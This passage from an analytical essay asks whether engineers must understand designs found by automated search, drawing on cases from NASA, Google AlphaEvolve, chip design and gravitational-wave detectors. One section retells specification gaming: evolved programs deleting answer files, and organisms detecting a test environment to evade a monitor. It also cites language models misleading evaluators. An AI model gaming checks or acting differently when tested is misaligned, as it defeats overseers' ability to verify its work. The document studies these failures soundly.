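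Part of the advantage may come from having no target, whether or not people are involved. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that objective functions can misdirect a search, and propose an automated method that selects only for novelty. A later interactive evolution system uses this idea by letting the user pick an interesting behaviour and then request a generation of novel descendants instead of direct ones, so the computer explores more between human choices.

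Picbreeder is evidence for letting people select designs, at least where nobody can write a good scoring function. It doesn't show that interpretability helps a search, because users judged the pictures and not the networks that generated them. A network nobody could understand survived as easily as a clear one if its picture was interesting. Researchers later found signs that some of the networks had evolved so that mutations changed their images in orderly ways. Such order could make a design easier to modify on purpose, but nobody had required it, and some images showed little of it.

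### Approving designs that machines produce

An approval rule can delay a design without making it worse. Suppose a search runs for 50 generations of one minute each, and a person needs ten minutes to review either one generation or the final design. If the person reviews only the final design, the process takes an hour and the search is unaffected. If the search has to wait for approval after every generation, it completes only five generations in that hour and will probably find a worse design. With no deadline, it could still complete all 50 in a little over nine hours. Quality can also fall if the reviewer rejects the best design and accepts a weaker one.

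Researchers have measured how a large increase in output affects human approval at software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that decided in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it. The developers used AI coding tools rather than searches that score thousands of programs, but the review step is much the same.

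| | Before the target | By the end of the study, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that received a written human comment still rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. If the company had required comments on the same share of pull requests as before, and reviewers had worked at the same pace, the total could have grown only about 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold. The company avoided that limit by relying more on automated review and on approvals without comment. Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't show how many changes they understood.

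Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to adoption than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably didn't come from extra rework. The delay may not be typical, since He and colleagues cite research on other projects where changes by AI agents were adopted faster but accepted less often.

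Close review became slower for everyone. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase, 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped close review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Developers submitted bug fixes more often after AI-written changes, but they also submitted new features more often, by almost the same amount. These measures can miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They also come from a company that had relaxed its human review, so they can't show whether stricter review would have prevented faults or blocked useful changes. Measuring a loss of design quality would require comparing the changes that reviewers rejected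 with those they accepted instead.

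## Designs from automated search in practical use

Engineers have used some designs found by automated search in spacecraft, data centres and chips. In each case they had to decide how to check an unfamiliar design and how much of it they needed to understand before using it. Once a design is in use, engineers also have to do work that a test score doesn't measure, such as finding faults and adapting the design when its requirements change.

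### NASA's evolved antenna

On 22 March 2006, NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. An evolutionary search produced the shape of their X-band microwave antennas. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the engineers used two evolutionary algorithms that represented and scored antennas differently, and built the best antenna from each.

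While those two antennas were in flight-qualification testing, the mission's requirements changed. The engineers made small changes to the algorithms, mostly to the scoring, and ran them again. Tech Briefs reports that they designed, built and tested two new prototypes within a month. NASA approved one of the new designs for the mission, and it became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

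The contractor for the mission's antennas had produced a human-designed alternative, a quadrifilar helix, which has four spiralling wires. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues compared its performance with that of the first pair of evolved antennas, but not with that of the antenna that flew. The best-documented advantage of the search is therefore the speed of the redesign.

Although no designer had a reason for each bend in the wire, the engineers could test the antenna because its shape is fixed and its requirements are simple to specify. It must send and receive strongly enough in the right directions at the right frequencies, which they could measure on the ground before launch.

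### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

A computing job needs both processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of one, the other is stranded, because no further job can use it. Google's scheduler, Borg, reduces this waste by ranking the machines that could take each job. AlphaEvolve started from the ranking rule already in use and found a better one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

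Here, c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Among other considerations, Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 20 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
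| C | 4 | 80 GB | 0.5 | 0.1 | −5.8 |

Machine C does worst because the job would leave it with 2 cores and 72 GB, and much of that memory might go unused for lack of cores. The last two terms of the formula penalise this imbalance. They are smallest when c and m are equal, which happens when the machine's free cores and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs.

Less obviously, the first two terms favour emptier machines. A machine that the job would fill exactly scores −4, well below machine B, even though an exact fit strands no resources. Anyone can see this preference in the formula, but the formula doesn't show why it helps on Google's workloads.

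The published code is seven lines long and misleadingly calls c the "CPU residual", which suggests the capacity left over after the job starts. A reader who trusted the name would conclude that the rule favors tight fits, the opposite of what it does. The code is short enough for an engineer to notice this in a minute, and to see that a job requesting no memory would make the formula divide by zero.

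Google DeepMind tested candidate rules in a simulator based on past workloads, then checked the best one on recent data that the search had not used. After Google introduced the rule everywhere, measurements confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers otherwise stranded resources equal to 0.7% of Google's total computing resources. By May 2025, it had been in use for over a year.

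Google could instead have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose the machines. Google DeepMind says it preferred AlphaEvolve because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. On this account, Google gave up no performance to get a readable rule. However, Google DeepMind gives no score for the neural network, so outsiders cannot tell how close the two were or how hard the engineers tried to improve the network. The rule also has only four inputs, and readable programs have tended to do well on such small problems.

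The formula can do only limited harm because Borg first removes every machine that can't run the job, and the formula just ranks the rest. A bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory. The same protection would apply if an unreadable neural network ranked the machines instead.

### Other code and circuits at Google

Google has used a similar safeguard for matrix multiplication. The program that trains its Gemini language models divides large matrices into blocks, and AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the block sizes. A poor choice makes the program slower but can't make its answer wrong. AlphaEvolve searched using half of a collection of real matrix sizes, and the engineers tested the rule on the other half. The new rule made the multiplication 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

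Checking took more work when the search could change the calculation itself. AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a standard implementation of a central step in transformers, by 32% in one configuration. It edited compiler-generated code that was meant for debugging rather than for people to edit. The system compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. This review adds to the work of using such a design, but Google DeepMind doesn't report how long it took.

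AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU AI chips. It wrote the change in Verilog, the language hardware engineers normally use, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Google DeepMind believes using a familiar language encouraged trust. But software used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

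A more recent circuit, designed by AlphaEvolve, may have been harder to understand. In May 2026, Google DeepMind quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as calling it "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next generation of TPUs. Google DeepMind gave no figure for the gain and didn't describe how engineers checked the circuit. However, an engineer can find a design counterintuitive and still understand it.

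The same announcement reports that AlphaEvolve found new rules for how Spanner, Google's database system, reorganises its files. This reorganising makes Spanner write more data to storage than users submit, and the new rules reduced the ratio of data written to data submitted by 20%. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months.

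### Radio chips that look random

Designers of radio-frequency chips usually start from a familiar template and adjust its dimensions. A 2026 talk at IEEE IMS, a microwave engineering conference, argued that there is no reason to consider this approach optimal. The objection is fair, but it doesn't establish how much better the alternatives are.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University tried searching without templates. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues designed metal structures that carry, filter, split or radiate signals on a chip. They trained a neural network to predict how a structure would behave, including how much of a signal entering one connection would leave through each of the others. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the structures and used these predictions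 to choose among them. Predicting a structure's behavior is much faster than fully simulating its electric and magnetic fields, so the search could consider far more shapes.

The group had some of the chips made and measured them. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* summarises a later article by Sengupta, which compares an amplifier's layout to a QR code. He reports in it that prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. He told The Engineer, for *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, that "humans cannot really understand" the layouts, "but they can work better."

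Many of the generated designs did not work, however, and people had to correct them, according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*. One possible reason is that a search guided by a neural network's predictions can favour structures for which the predictions are wrong. A second group, at the University of Southern California, avoided this risk by checking each change with a full simulation. Gruet (2026) reports in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* that this group has also had designs built, and that they too are nearly impossible to interpret.

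An engineer can know how such a structure behaves at its connections without knowing what each piece of metal contributes. That may be enough to use the chip but not to repair its design. Suppose a filter meant to block signals at 60 GHz blocks them at 62 GHz instead. The engineer may know which strip of metal to lengthen if the filter follows a template. But changing any piece of a random-looking pattern may affect everything else, so the easiest fix is probably to run another search.

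To measure how much performance would be lost by requiring readable layouts, someone would have to search the templates just as thoroughly, with the same targets and manufacturing process. The reported advantage is over existing circuits, so it doesn't measure that loss. The work is still largely at the research stage. In 2025, Sengupta began leading a government and industry effort to automate radio chip design, with a grant of nearly $10 million, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025).

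### Gravitational-wave detectors found by computer

Physicists did much more to explain the results of a search for new gravitational-wave detectors. A gravitational wave slightly stretches and squeezes space as it passes. The LIGO detectors measure this distortion by sending laser light along two perpendicular 4 km arms and combining the returning beams. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for arrangements of lasers and mirrors that would measure it better.

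Ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways. Krenn and colleagues started with a grid full of optical parts and had the search adjust the properties of each part and the distances between them, instead of trying arrangements one at a time. A three-by-three grid had up to 187 of these adjustable values. Changing them could also change the layout, because a mirror set to let nearly all the light through has almost the same effect as no mirror.

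The program ran about 1,000 local searches in parallel. Each started from an earlier design, usually a good one, and adjusted it in small steps that improved its simulated sensitivity. Other processes removed parts that had no effect. The project took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on a single processor.

The physicists used Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors, as their baseline. They kept its layout but adjusted more than 50 of its settings separately for each target. This let them distinguish the benefit of a new layout from that of better settings. The table gives the largest gain in sensitivity within each frequency range.

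| Target | Frequencies | Gain over original Voyager | Gain over adjusted Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Neutron stars after a merger | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

A comparison with the original Voyager would have greatly exaggerated a new layout's value for observing early black holes. Average gains were also smaller than these maximums, and the average for supernovae was 1.6 times.

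When the simulator checked sensitivity at too few frequencies, the search found designs with very narrow peaks at exactly those frequencies. Krenn and colleagues used 100 frequencies to prevent this. AlphaEvolve had exploited similarly sparse checks in mathematical problems.

### How the physicists explained the detectors

The grid designs were far too complicated to build, so Krenn and colleagues simplified the most promising ones. They set each mirror to let through as much or as little light as possible, and kept the change if it hardly affected sensitivity. This removed most of the lasers. They also shortened long sections and replaced groups of parts that acted as one mirror, then optimised the remaining settings again.

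The researchers could then recognise what the main parts did. Most of the designs they examined used an unusual L-shaped arrangement in which light enters each arm from the side. This arrangement responds to gravitational waves in the same way as LIGO but needs less powerful lasers. The general-purpose design uses two 36-watt lasers, compared with Voyager's single 152-watt laser.

In the supernova design, the pressure of light moves mirrors that weigh only 10 grams. The physicists repeated the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move, and found that the moving mirrors amplify the signal about a thousandfold while increasing the noise only slightly. Krenn and colleagues recognised this as a new form of an effect that physicists had already studied in LIGO's layout.

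The design for observing neutron stars after a merger was the least intuitive of the three that the researchers describe in detail. They accepted half the sensitivity to get a simpler version. If the loss were the same at every frequency, the simpler detector would have half the range and cover an eighth of the volume, so it would observe about an eighth as many events. It would still be about twice as sensitive as the adjusted Voyager, because the original design was 4.1 times as sensitive on average.

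This is one of the few cases where researchers gave up a known amount of performance for a simpler design. The simpler detector would also be easier to build, so the loss wasn't only for the sake of understanding it. The gains over Voyager don't measure how much performance is lost by requiring a design people can understand, because people eventually understood the main principles of several of the new layouts.

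After simplifying the designs, the physicists found that some had unacceptable thermal noise, caused by heat in the mirror coatings. The score used in the search had not included this noise. They traced the problem in two of the designs to short cavities between mirrors, where the laser beam was too narrow. They raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres, which allows a wider beam, and optimised the designs again. Engineers would still need better mirror coatings to get the full benefit of the general-purpose design at low frequencies.

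The L-shaped layout also needs two lasers whose light waves stay precisely in step, which may be too difficult with current technology. Because the physicists understood the design, they were able to suggest splitting the light from one laser instead. All of this work was in simulation, and nobody had built any of the detectors.

### What readability is worth after deployment

A readable design can be the better choice despite a lower test score if it helps people find faults. Suppose a neural network recovers 0.8% of a data centre's capacity and a readable rule recovers 0.7%. A fault in the network then leaves a tenth of the machines idle for four days while engineers find the cause. The lost capacity is about 0.11% of the year's total, which is more than the network's 0.1% advantage. If engineers could have found a similar fault in the readable rule within an hour, the rule would have recovered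 more capacity that year. These numbers are invented, and Google DeepMind publishes no fault rates or repair times for its scheduler.

Readability also makes a design easier to change, but sometimes engineers can repeat the search instead. When the requirements changed, NASA's engineers didn't need to know which bend in the wire to move, because they could evolve a new antenna within a month. This works if the search software and a good simulator are still available and there is time to test the new design. It's less useful during an outage, when an engineer may need to change a rule within minutes.

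Requirements often change because people don't know exactly what they want at the start. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* observes that many details of a scientific experiment emerge only once the work is under way. Thermal noise was one such detail for the detector designs. Rerunning the search couldn't have fixed the problem until somebody had recognised it and decided how to change the limits.

Readability matters more for safety approval when engineers can't test a design completely. The ST5 antenna had a narrow job that engineers could measure directly. A program may have more possible inputs than anyone could test, so Google's experts had to reason about the FlashAttention code as well as run it. Even so, approval may require only a proof that the new code gives the same results as the old, not an explanation of why it is faster.

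Performance under new conditions is harder to test in advance. The evolved tone discriminator worked perfectly on one part of one chip and less well elsewhere. Searches for software can overfit too, and *CVEvolve* (2026) warns of this in scientific data processing when researchers keep no separate test data. Such data help only if they resemble the conditions in which the design will be used. People can consider how a readable rule would behave outside those conditions, although it may not perform any better there. Google's scheduling rule, for example, is tailored to Google's machines and workloads, so another company would have to test it again.

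### Failures and alternatives that nobody reports

Companies and universities have more reason to publicise designs that worked than designs they abandoned. Google DeepMind's 2026 announcement lists successes in genetics, logistics, finance and other fields, but omits how many searches produced nothing useful and how many designs engineers rejected because they couldn't understand them. A list of successes can't show whether unreadable designs fail more often after deployment.

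The performance lost by requiring readable designs is even harder to estimate because these cases lack comparable alternatives. Google DeepMind reports no performance figures for the neural network it decided against, and the radio-chip results don't include an equally thorough search among readable templates. NASA's contractor built an alternative antenna, but it was a conventional human design, not the result of a search restricted to shapes people could explain.

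## Arguments for and against requiring that discovered designs be understood

The practical cases can't settle whether engineers should insist on understanding the designs a search produces. People on both sides also argue from general premises about trust, competition and the limits of tests.

### Flint's case for understandable designs

In *Search versus design* (2020), Alex Flint distinguishes two ways of solving an engineering problem, search and design. In design, people build something from materials they understand, alternating between construction and factorization. In construction, they join parts until something works. In factorization, they rearrange the result into pieces that each have a short description. A programmer might, for example, move forty lines of code into a function described as "waits for the server to finish, but gives up after a minute". Flint regards search as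 construction without factorization.

He defines three terms:

- A helpful story is a description of an artifact that is both simple and accurate. It is accurate if people can treat the artifact as though it were as simple as the story without coming to harm or being surprised.
- An abstraction layer is an artifact together with a helpful story about it.
- A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, with only a limited amount of construction joining them.

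A neural network that labels photographs as cats or dogs can be an abstraction layer, because "put in a photograph and get a label" is a helpful story. It isn't a comprehensible artifact, because nobody can divide it into parts that have their own stories. A car is a comprehensible artifact, because its engine has a story, and so do the engine's parts. Limiting the number of parts in each artifact keeps each step of checking small. If every artifact has at most ten parts, six levels are enough for a million components, but a person checking one artifact has to consider at most ten stories and how the parts fit together.

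Flint's argument has these premises:

- People should use a sophisticated design where failure is dangerous only if they have good grounds to trust it.
- Tests alone provide such grounds only for simple designs. For other designs, people also need to understand how the parts work.
- A search that rewards only performance will almost never produce a design that people can take apart in this way, because such designs are a tiny share of the space.

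He concludes that people shouldn't trust the results of such searches in dangerous settings and should instead find ways to produce designs they can understand.

To support the premise about tests, Flint imagines a program that must sort lists of whole numbers, where one wrong answer would kill many people. Any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, so a neural network might pass every test and still fail beyond them. Another program could instead go through the list, swap any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeat. After one pass the largest number is at the end, after two passes the two largest are in place, and so on. This reasoning covers lists of every length, including those nobody has tested.

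The best reply is that sorting is an unusually favourable example. Flint acknowledges that people know how to write a sorting program, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises cats without some kind of search. One participant in the discussion of *Reply to Paul Christiano's Inaccessible Information* agrees that design's success in other fields is a reason for hope, but objects that in AI it is "being badly outperformed by search". The size of that gap depends on which decisions people leave to the search. Google DeepMind gave its game-playing program AlphaZero the rules of Go, while its successor, MuZero, learned its own model of the game and played only slightly better.

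Flint proposes automating design so that it can benefit from more computing power, as search does. Researchers could modify search algorithms to produce artifacts and stories together, or study how engineers work and automate parts of the process. He concedes that nobody knew how to do this in 2020. As a start, he recorded his own thinking every ten minutes while writing a small program over about five hours. The work felt less like searching than like following recipes he already knew, though he notes that an algorithmic puzzle might have felt different.

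His notes also show that human design needs tests. When an online service returned an error code, he assumed that it had the usual meaning. This explanation was simple but inaccurate, and he spent time fixing the wrong problem. He had to try more inputs to find out that the service used the code differently.

Today's evolutionary coding agents partly implement his proposal, because their language models write programs with names and comments. But the usual score measures only what the program does, so an inaccurate name or comment doesn't lower it. The misleading name "CPU residual" in Google's scheduling rule is an example.

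Flint's requirement is looser than a limit on size. He agrees with Rudin that people should prefer interpretable models to explanations added later, but he would also accept a complicated model with an accurate manual. People understand a screwdriver by looking at it and a 3D printer by reading its instructions. A search that could produce such manuals might therefore have a smaller optimum gap than one restricted to short formulas.

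### Designs that satisfied the score but not the purpose

A more practical argument for the requirement is that a search can produce designs that score well only because of flaws in the scoring method. A high score is therefore not enough reason to use a design, and somebody has to find out why the design scored well.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 firsthand accounts of surprising results. In one, engineers used GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, on a program that sometimes sorted lists incorrectly. Their tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, researchers scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring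 code then gave perfect marks to it and to others.

An evolved lens system performed twice as well as the best earlier solutions and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Nobody had thought to limit the thickness, because no expert would have proposed such a lens.

The hardest cases for testing are designs that behave differently during a test. To stop simulated organisms from evolving faster reproduction, Charles Ofria paused the simulation after each mutation, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. The surviving organisms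 now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still reproduce faster afterwards.

These stories support the claim that scores can mislead more than the claim that people must understand the winning design. Ofria solved his problem by tracking reproduction rates in the main environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Robert Feldt became suspicious of his evolved aircraft brakes because they were almost perfect almost immediately. The brakes applied such large forces that the simulator's numbers overflowed and it recorded a force of zero. In other cases, researchers found the problem just by watching a video of a simulated creature that was supposed to be jumping.

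Looking inside the design mattered more in an experiment on learning, in which simulated agents had to find out which objects were food and which were poison. The best neural networks did this very well, but when the researchers examined them, they found that the networks had almost no connections and ignored most of the information about the objects. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its last choice. More tests with the same alternation would have produced the same perfect score. Tests in random order would have exposed the problem without inspection, but the researchers first had to realise that the order mattered.

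Restricting a search to readable designs wouldn't have prevented many of these failures. A program that returns an empty list, for example, is faulty but very easy to read. Readability helps people notice such faults, but they need to read only the designs they might use, not every candidate.

The collection can't show how often searches go wrong in this way, because the organisers chose the most striking stories from 90 submissions. Some of the surprises were also improvements. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots that drove towards a light, and many of them did so by spinning. A well-known hand-made solution steers smoothly towards the light but needs delicate balance. An engineer who accepted only familiar behaviour would have rejected the spinning robots, even though they worked at higher speeds, coped better with differences between individual robots, and got stuck in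 corners less often.

### Searches without a fixed goal

An open-ended search keeps producing new kinds of design instead of approaching one target. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that such searches are harder to control because their results are further removed from anything the experimenter specifies. They distinguish three levels:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants.
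- The explicit incentives are what the search actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if the search produces agents that can learn.

They use biological evolution as an example, supposing that its ideal objective was beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, and the resulting agents have incentives such as hunger, which kept their ancestors alive but now contributes to obesity. The explicit incentive in an ordinary search usually translates the goal directly, but in an open-ended search it is a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something useful. This makes the experimenter in an open-ended search more like the regulator of an economy than a product designer.

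If people can learn little from a score about what a design will do, they have more reason to examine the design itself. But Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a possible drawback of strict control. They compare a society whose scientists work on anything and share everything with one where a central agency controls research. The controlled society would probably discover much less, though the free one might also discover and publish new weapons.

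Ecoffet and colleagues cite mixed evidence from breeding and ecology. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations without understanding how a fox's brain works. But an attempt to increase honey production resulted in "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged the wildlife without solving the problem they were brought in for. The researchers offer few firm recommendations. One experiment they suggest is to copy a running search, continue each copy with different random choices, and measure how far the results diverge. Similar results would suggest that people can predict roughly what such a search will produce.

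Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115*, expected safety work on open-ended search to closely resemble the work needed for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning. He thought the same problems would need solving, though their difficulty would differ. If he is right, open-ended search strengthens the existing arguments for understanding designs but doesn't add a new one.

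Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, think the difference is larger. They use a definition of open-endedness based on an observer who tries to predict a system's outputs. Some later designs must be harder to predict, however many the observer has already studied, but studying more designs must also improve the observer's predictions, so that design 500 is easier to predict after 400 designs than after 100. A safety check on design 101 is therefore weak evidence about the safety of design 500, so they call for continuous checks instead of one approval.

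This definition counts a search as open-ended only if people can learn from the designs it produces. However, people can learn to predict a design's behaviour from examples without knowing what causes it, so meeting the definition doesn't guarantee understanding.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, where improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They give examples but no proof. The public registry for OpenClaw, an AI agent, grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days of launch, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This example shows that rapid growth and poor security occurred together, but not that they had to occur together. A trade-off is unavoidable only for systems already on the Pareto front of the three objectives.

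One measure they propose, a complexity budget, is close to an interpretability constraint. It would limit how much more complex or novel each design may be than the one before, so that reviewers could keep up. They don't estimate how many discoveries it would prevent. They answer the objection that constraints could destroy the benefits of open-ended search by saying that they don't want to restrict its development broadly, and that early analysis may prevent harsher regulation later.

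### Competition from systems without human approval

The best-known argument from competition is about human approval of actions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen compares AI systems that only give people information with systems that act on their own. He argues from these premises:

- Waiting for a person makes a system slower, and eventually less accurate too.
- A system that can act can also do nothing but give advice, so with enough data to learn when to act, it can always do at least as well as one that only advises.
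- Businesses and armies that use the better system will outcompete those that don't.

He concludes that people will generally choose systems that act over systems that only give advice, unless the ones that act are considerably worse. The premise about advice is another form of the subset argument, which implies that the optimum gap is at least zero.

Branwen supports the premise about speed with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a person accounts for half of the time a trading system takes to make a decision, the system can never become more than twice as fast, however much engineers improve the rest. He also gives the example of chess teams made up of a person and a computer. At first, a strong player chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. *Aren't AIs just tools?*,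 from the website of a book on the dangers of AI, makes the narrower point that users want systems that act, so AI companies build them.

Branwen's only remark about understanding is that a linear model may be very safe and predictable, but that it would be hopeless to expect everyone to use one instead of a neural network. The obvious reply to extending his argument to understanding is that people can study a design once, before using it. Google's scheduling rule, for example, ranks machines without anyone having to reread it.

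The argument still applies to the time before a design goes into use. Suppose a search takes 30 days and reviewers need ten more to understand the result, which lengthens the process by a third. If the search becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 40 days to 13, while a competitor who skips the review goes from 30 days to three. Even an instant search would leave the ten days of review. This delay matters more if designs become obsolete within weeks than if one design stays in use for years.

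Competition can also hurt firms that give up too much control. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that nearly collapsed in 2012 after faulty trading software lost it about $440 million in under an hour. He suggests, perhaps rightly, that no firm in that business could involve many people in its decisions and stay profitable, but having so few people involved also made it hard to intervene in time.

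The argument also assumes that competitors are free to skip the requirement. If a regulator imposes it on all firms in a market, none of them loses customers to a less careful domestic rival, although firms in other countries may still have an advantage. Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but he expects the pressure to remain. He lists Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) as an opposing view, in which specialised tools win economically despite the advantages of systems that act.

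### Medicines that work without an explanation

Opponents of the requirement can also point out that people already rely on many things they can't explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane identified its main mechanism in 1971. Doctors still disagree about how paracetamol works. Opponents can argue that if large trials are enough to justify taking an unexplained drug, they should be enough to justify using an unexplained circuit or program.

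The comparison also shows that an explanation cannot replace testing. Chemists used what they had learned about aspirin to develop painkillers that would be gentler on the stomach. One of these, rofecoxib, reached the market in 1999. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

But using a medicine without knowing how it works takes a lot of testing. Trials take years, companies keep collecting reports of side effects afterwards, and doctors can stop prescribing the drug. Trial results apply to new patients because human bodies are broadly alike and every tablet contains the same chemical. An automated search may produce a new design every week, and each would need its own trial. Trials can also leave out the people who will be harmed. In the late 1950s, doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women without adequate tests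 of its effects on unborn children, and thousands of babies were born with severe malformations. Better tests could have prevented this, even though no one understood how the drug caused the damage until decades later.

The comparison with medicines is a good argument against always requiring an explanation, but a weaker argument for using any particular unexplained design, unless someone has tested that design as thoroughly as a medicine.

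### Designs that only look understandable

The requirement could also defeat itself. Every automatic measure of interpretability is an imperfect substitute for people's understanding, and searches tend to exploit such imperfections. A search that rewards the measure may therefore produce designs that score well but are no easier to understand. For example, adding useless blocks to an image classifier could raise its introspectability score.

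A related problem arises with a 2018 method by Wu and colleagues, who trained neural networks for medical prediction and rewarded them for being easy to approximate with a small decision tree that doctors could read. Flint objects that this only makes the network's outputs resemble the tree's, and reveals nothing about how the network reaches them. On one yes-or-no task, the network and its tree agreed on about 85–90% of test cases. At that rate, the tree would contradict the network for about 100 to 150 of every 1,000 patients, and a doctor who relied on the tree wouldn't know which ones.

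If people judge the designs, the same problem can arise from persuasion. Sheth and colleagues cite research by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models learned to mislead their evaluators with wrong answers that sounded convincing. A search rewarded for explanations that people like could also produce explanations that are convincing but wrong.

One remedy, suggested in a comment on *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, is to separate the choice of an answer from the choice of how to present it. A search could select designs for their performance and measured structure, while a separate system that is not rewarded for persuading anyone explains the chosen design. Flint would rather produce artifacts and stories together, because he expects explaining a finished design to be much harder.

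It may be possible to keep both advantages by scoring an explanation only on how well it helps people predict what the design will do. Readers would study the explanation, then predict the design's behavior on inputs they haven't seen. An attractive but false explanation would lead to wrong predictions. However, the check covers only a limited number of cases, so an explanation could pass it and still be wrong about rare ones. It also takes people's time, which limits how many designs a search could score.

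### How much testing can establish

The value of tests depends on how many cases matter and how well the tests represent them. If there are few enough possible inputs, tests can cover all of them. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for a program that forwards one of several input signals. The winning program seemed too short to work, and its developers suspected an error in the scoring. They ran it on every possible case, and it was always right, so they knew that it worked before they discovered that it relied on the order in which the system applied its rules.

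When a design has too many possible inputs to test them all, testing can only put a likely upper bound on its failure rate. If it fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 tests without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Even then, a data centre that makes a billion decisions a day could have almost a thousand failures daily.

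This calculation requires tests drawn at random from the conditions in which the design will be used. Ofria's organisms violated that assumption by responding to the test environment itself. The calculation also fails if the same tests are used to select the winning design and to certify it, since the winner may have scored well by luck. Tests also can't sample conditions that don't exist yet, such as the road layouts that a driving program will encounter in five years.

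Flint's claim that tests suffice only for simple designs is therefore too broad. A complicated design may need only modest testing if its failures do little harm and it operates under stable conditions, as with a rule that occasionally wastes some memory. If a single failure would be catastrophic, tests may not be enough even for a simple design.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every case, as the explanation of the sorting program did, and a computer can check a proof that no person has understood. With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a machine writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small, heavily scrutinised program confirms that each step, elegant or not, follows from the rules of logic.

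In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, many of them with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). A mathematician who spent a week on each would need about 14 years to read them all, but computers can check the Lean proofs before then. People can therefore rely on a formally proved theorem before anyone knows why it is true. The manuscripts without formal proofs still need expert readers, and OpenAI warns that their results may contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026).

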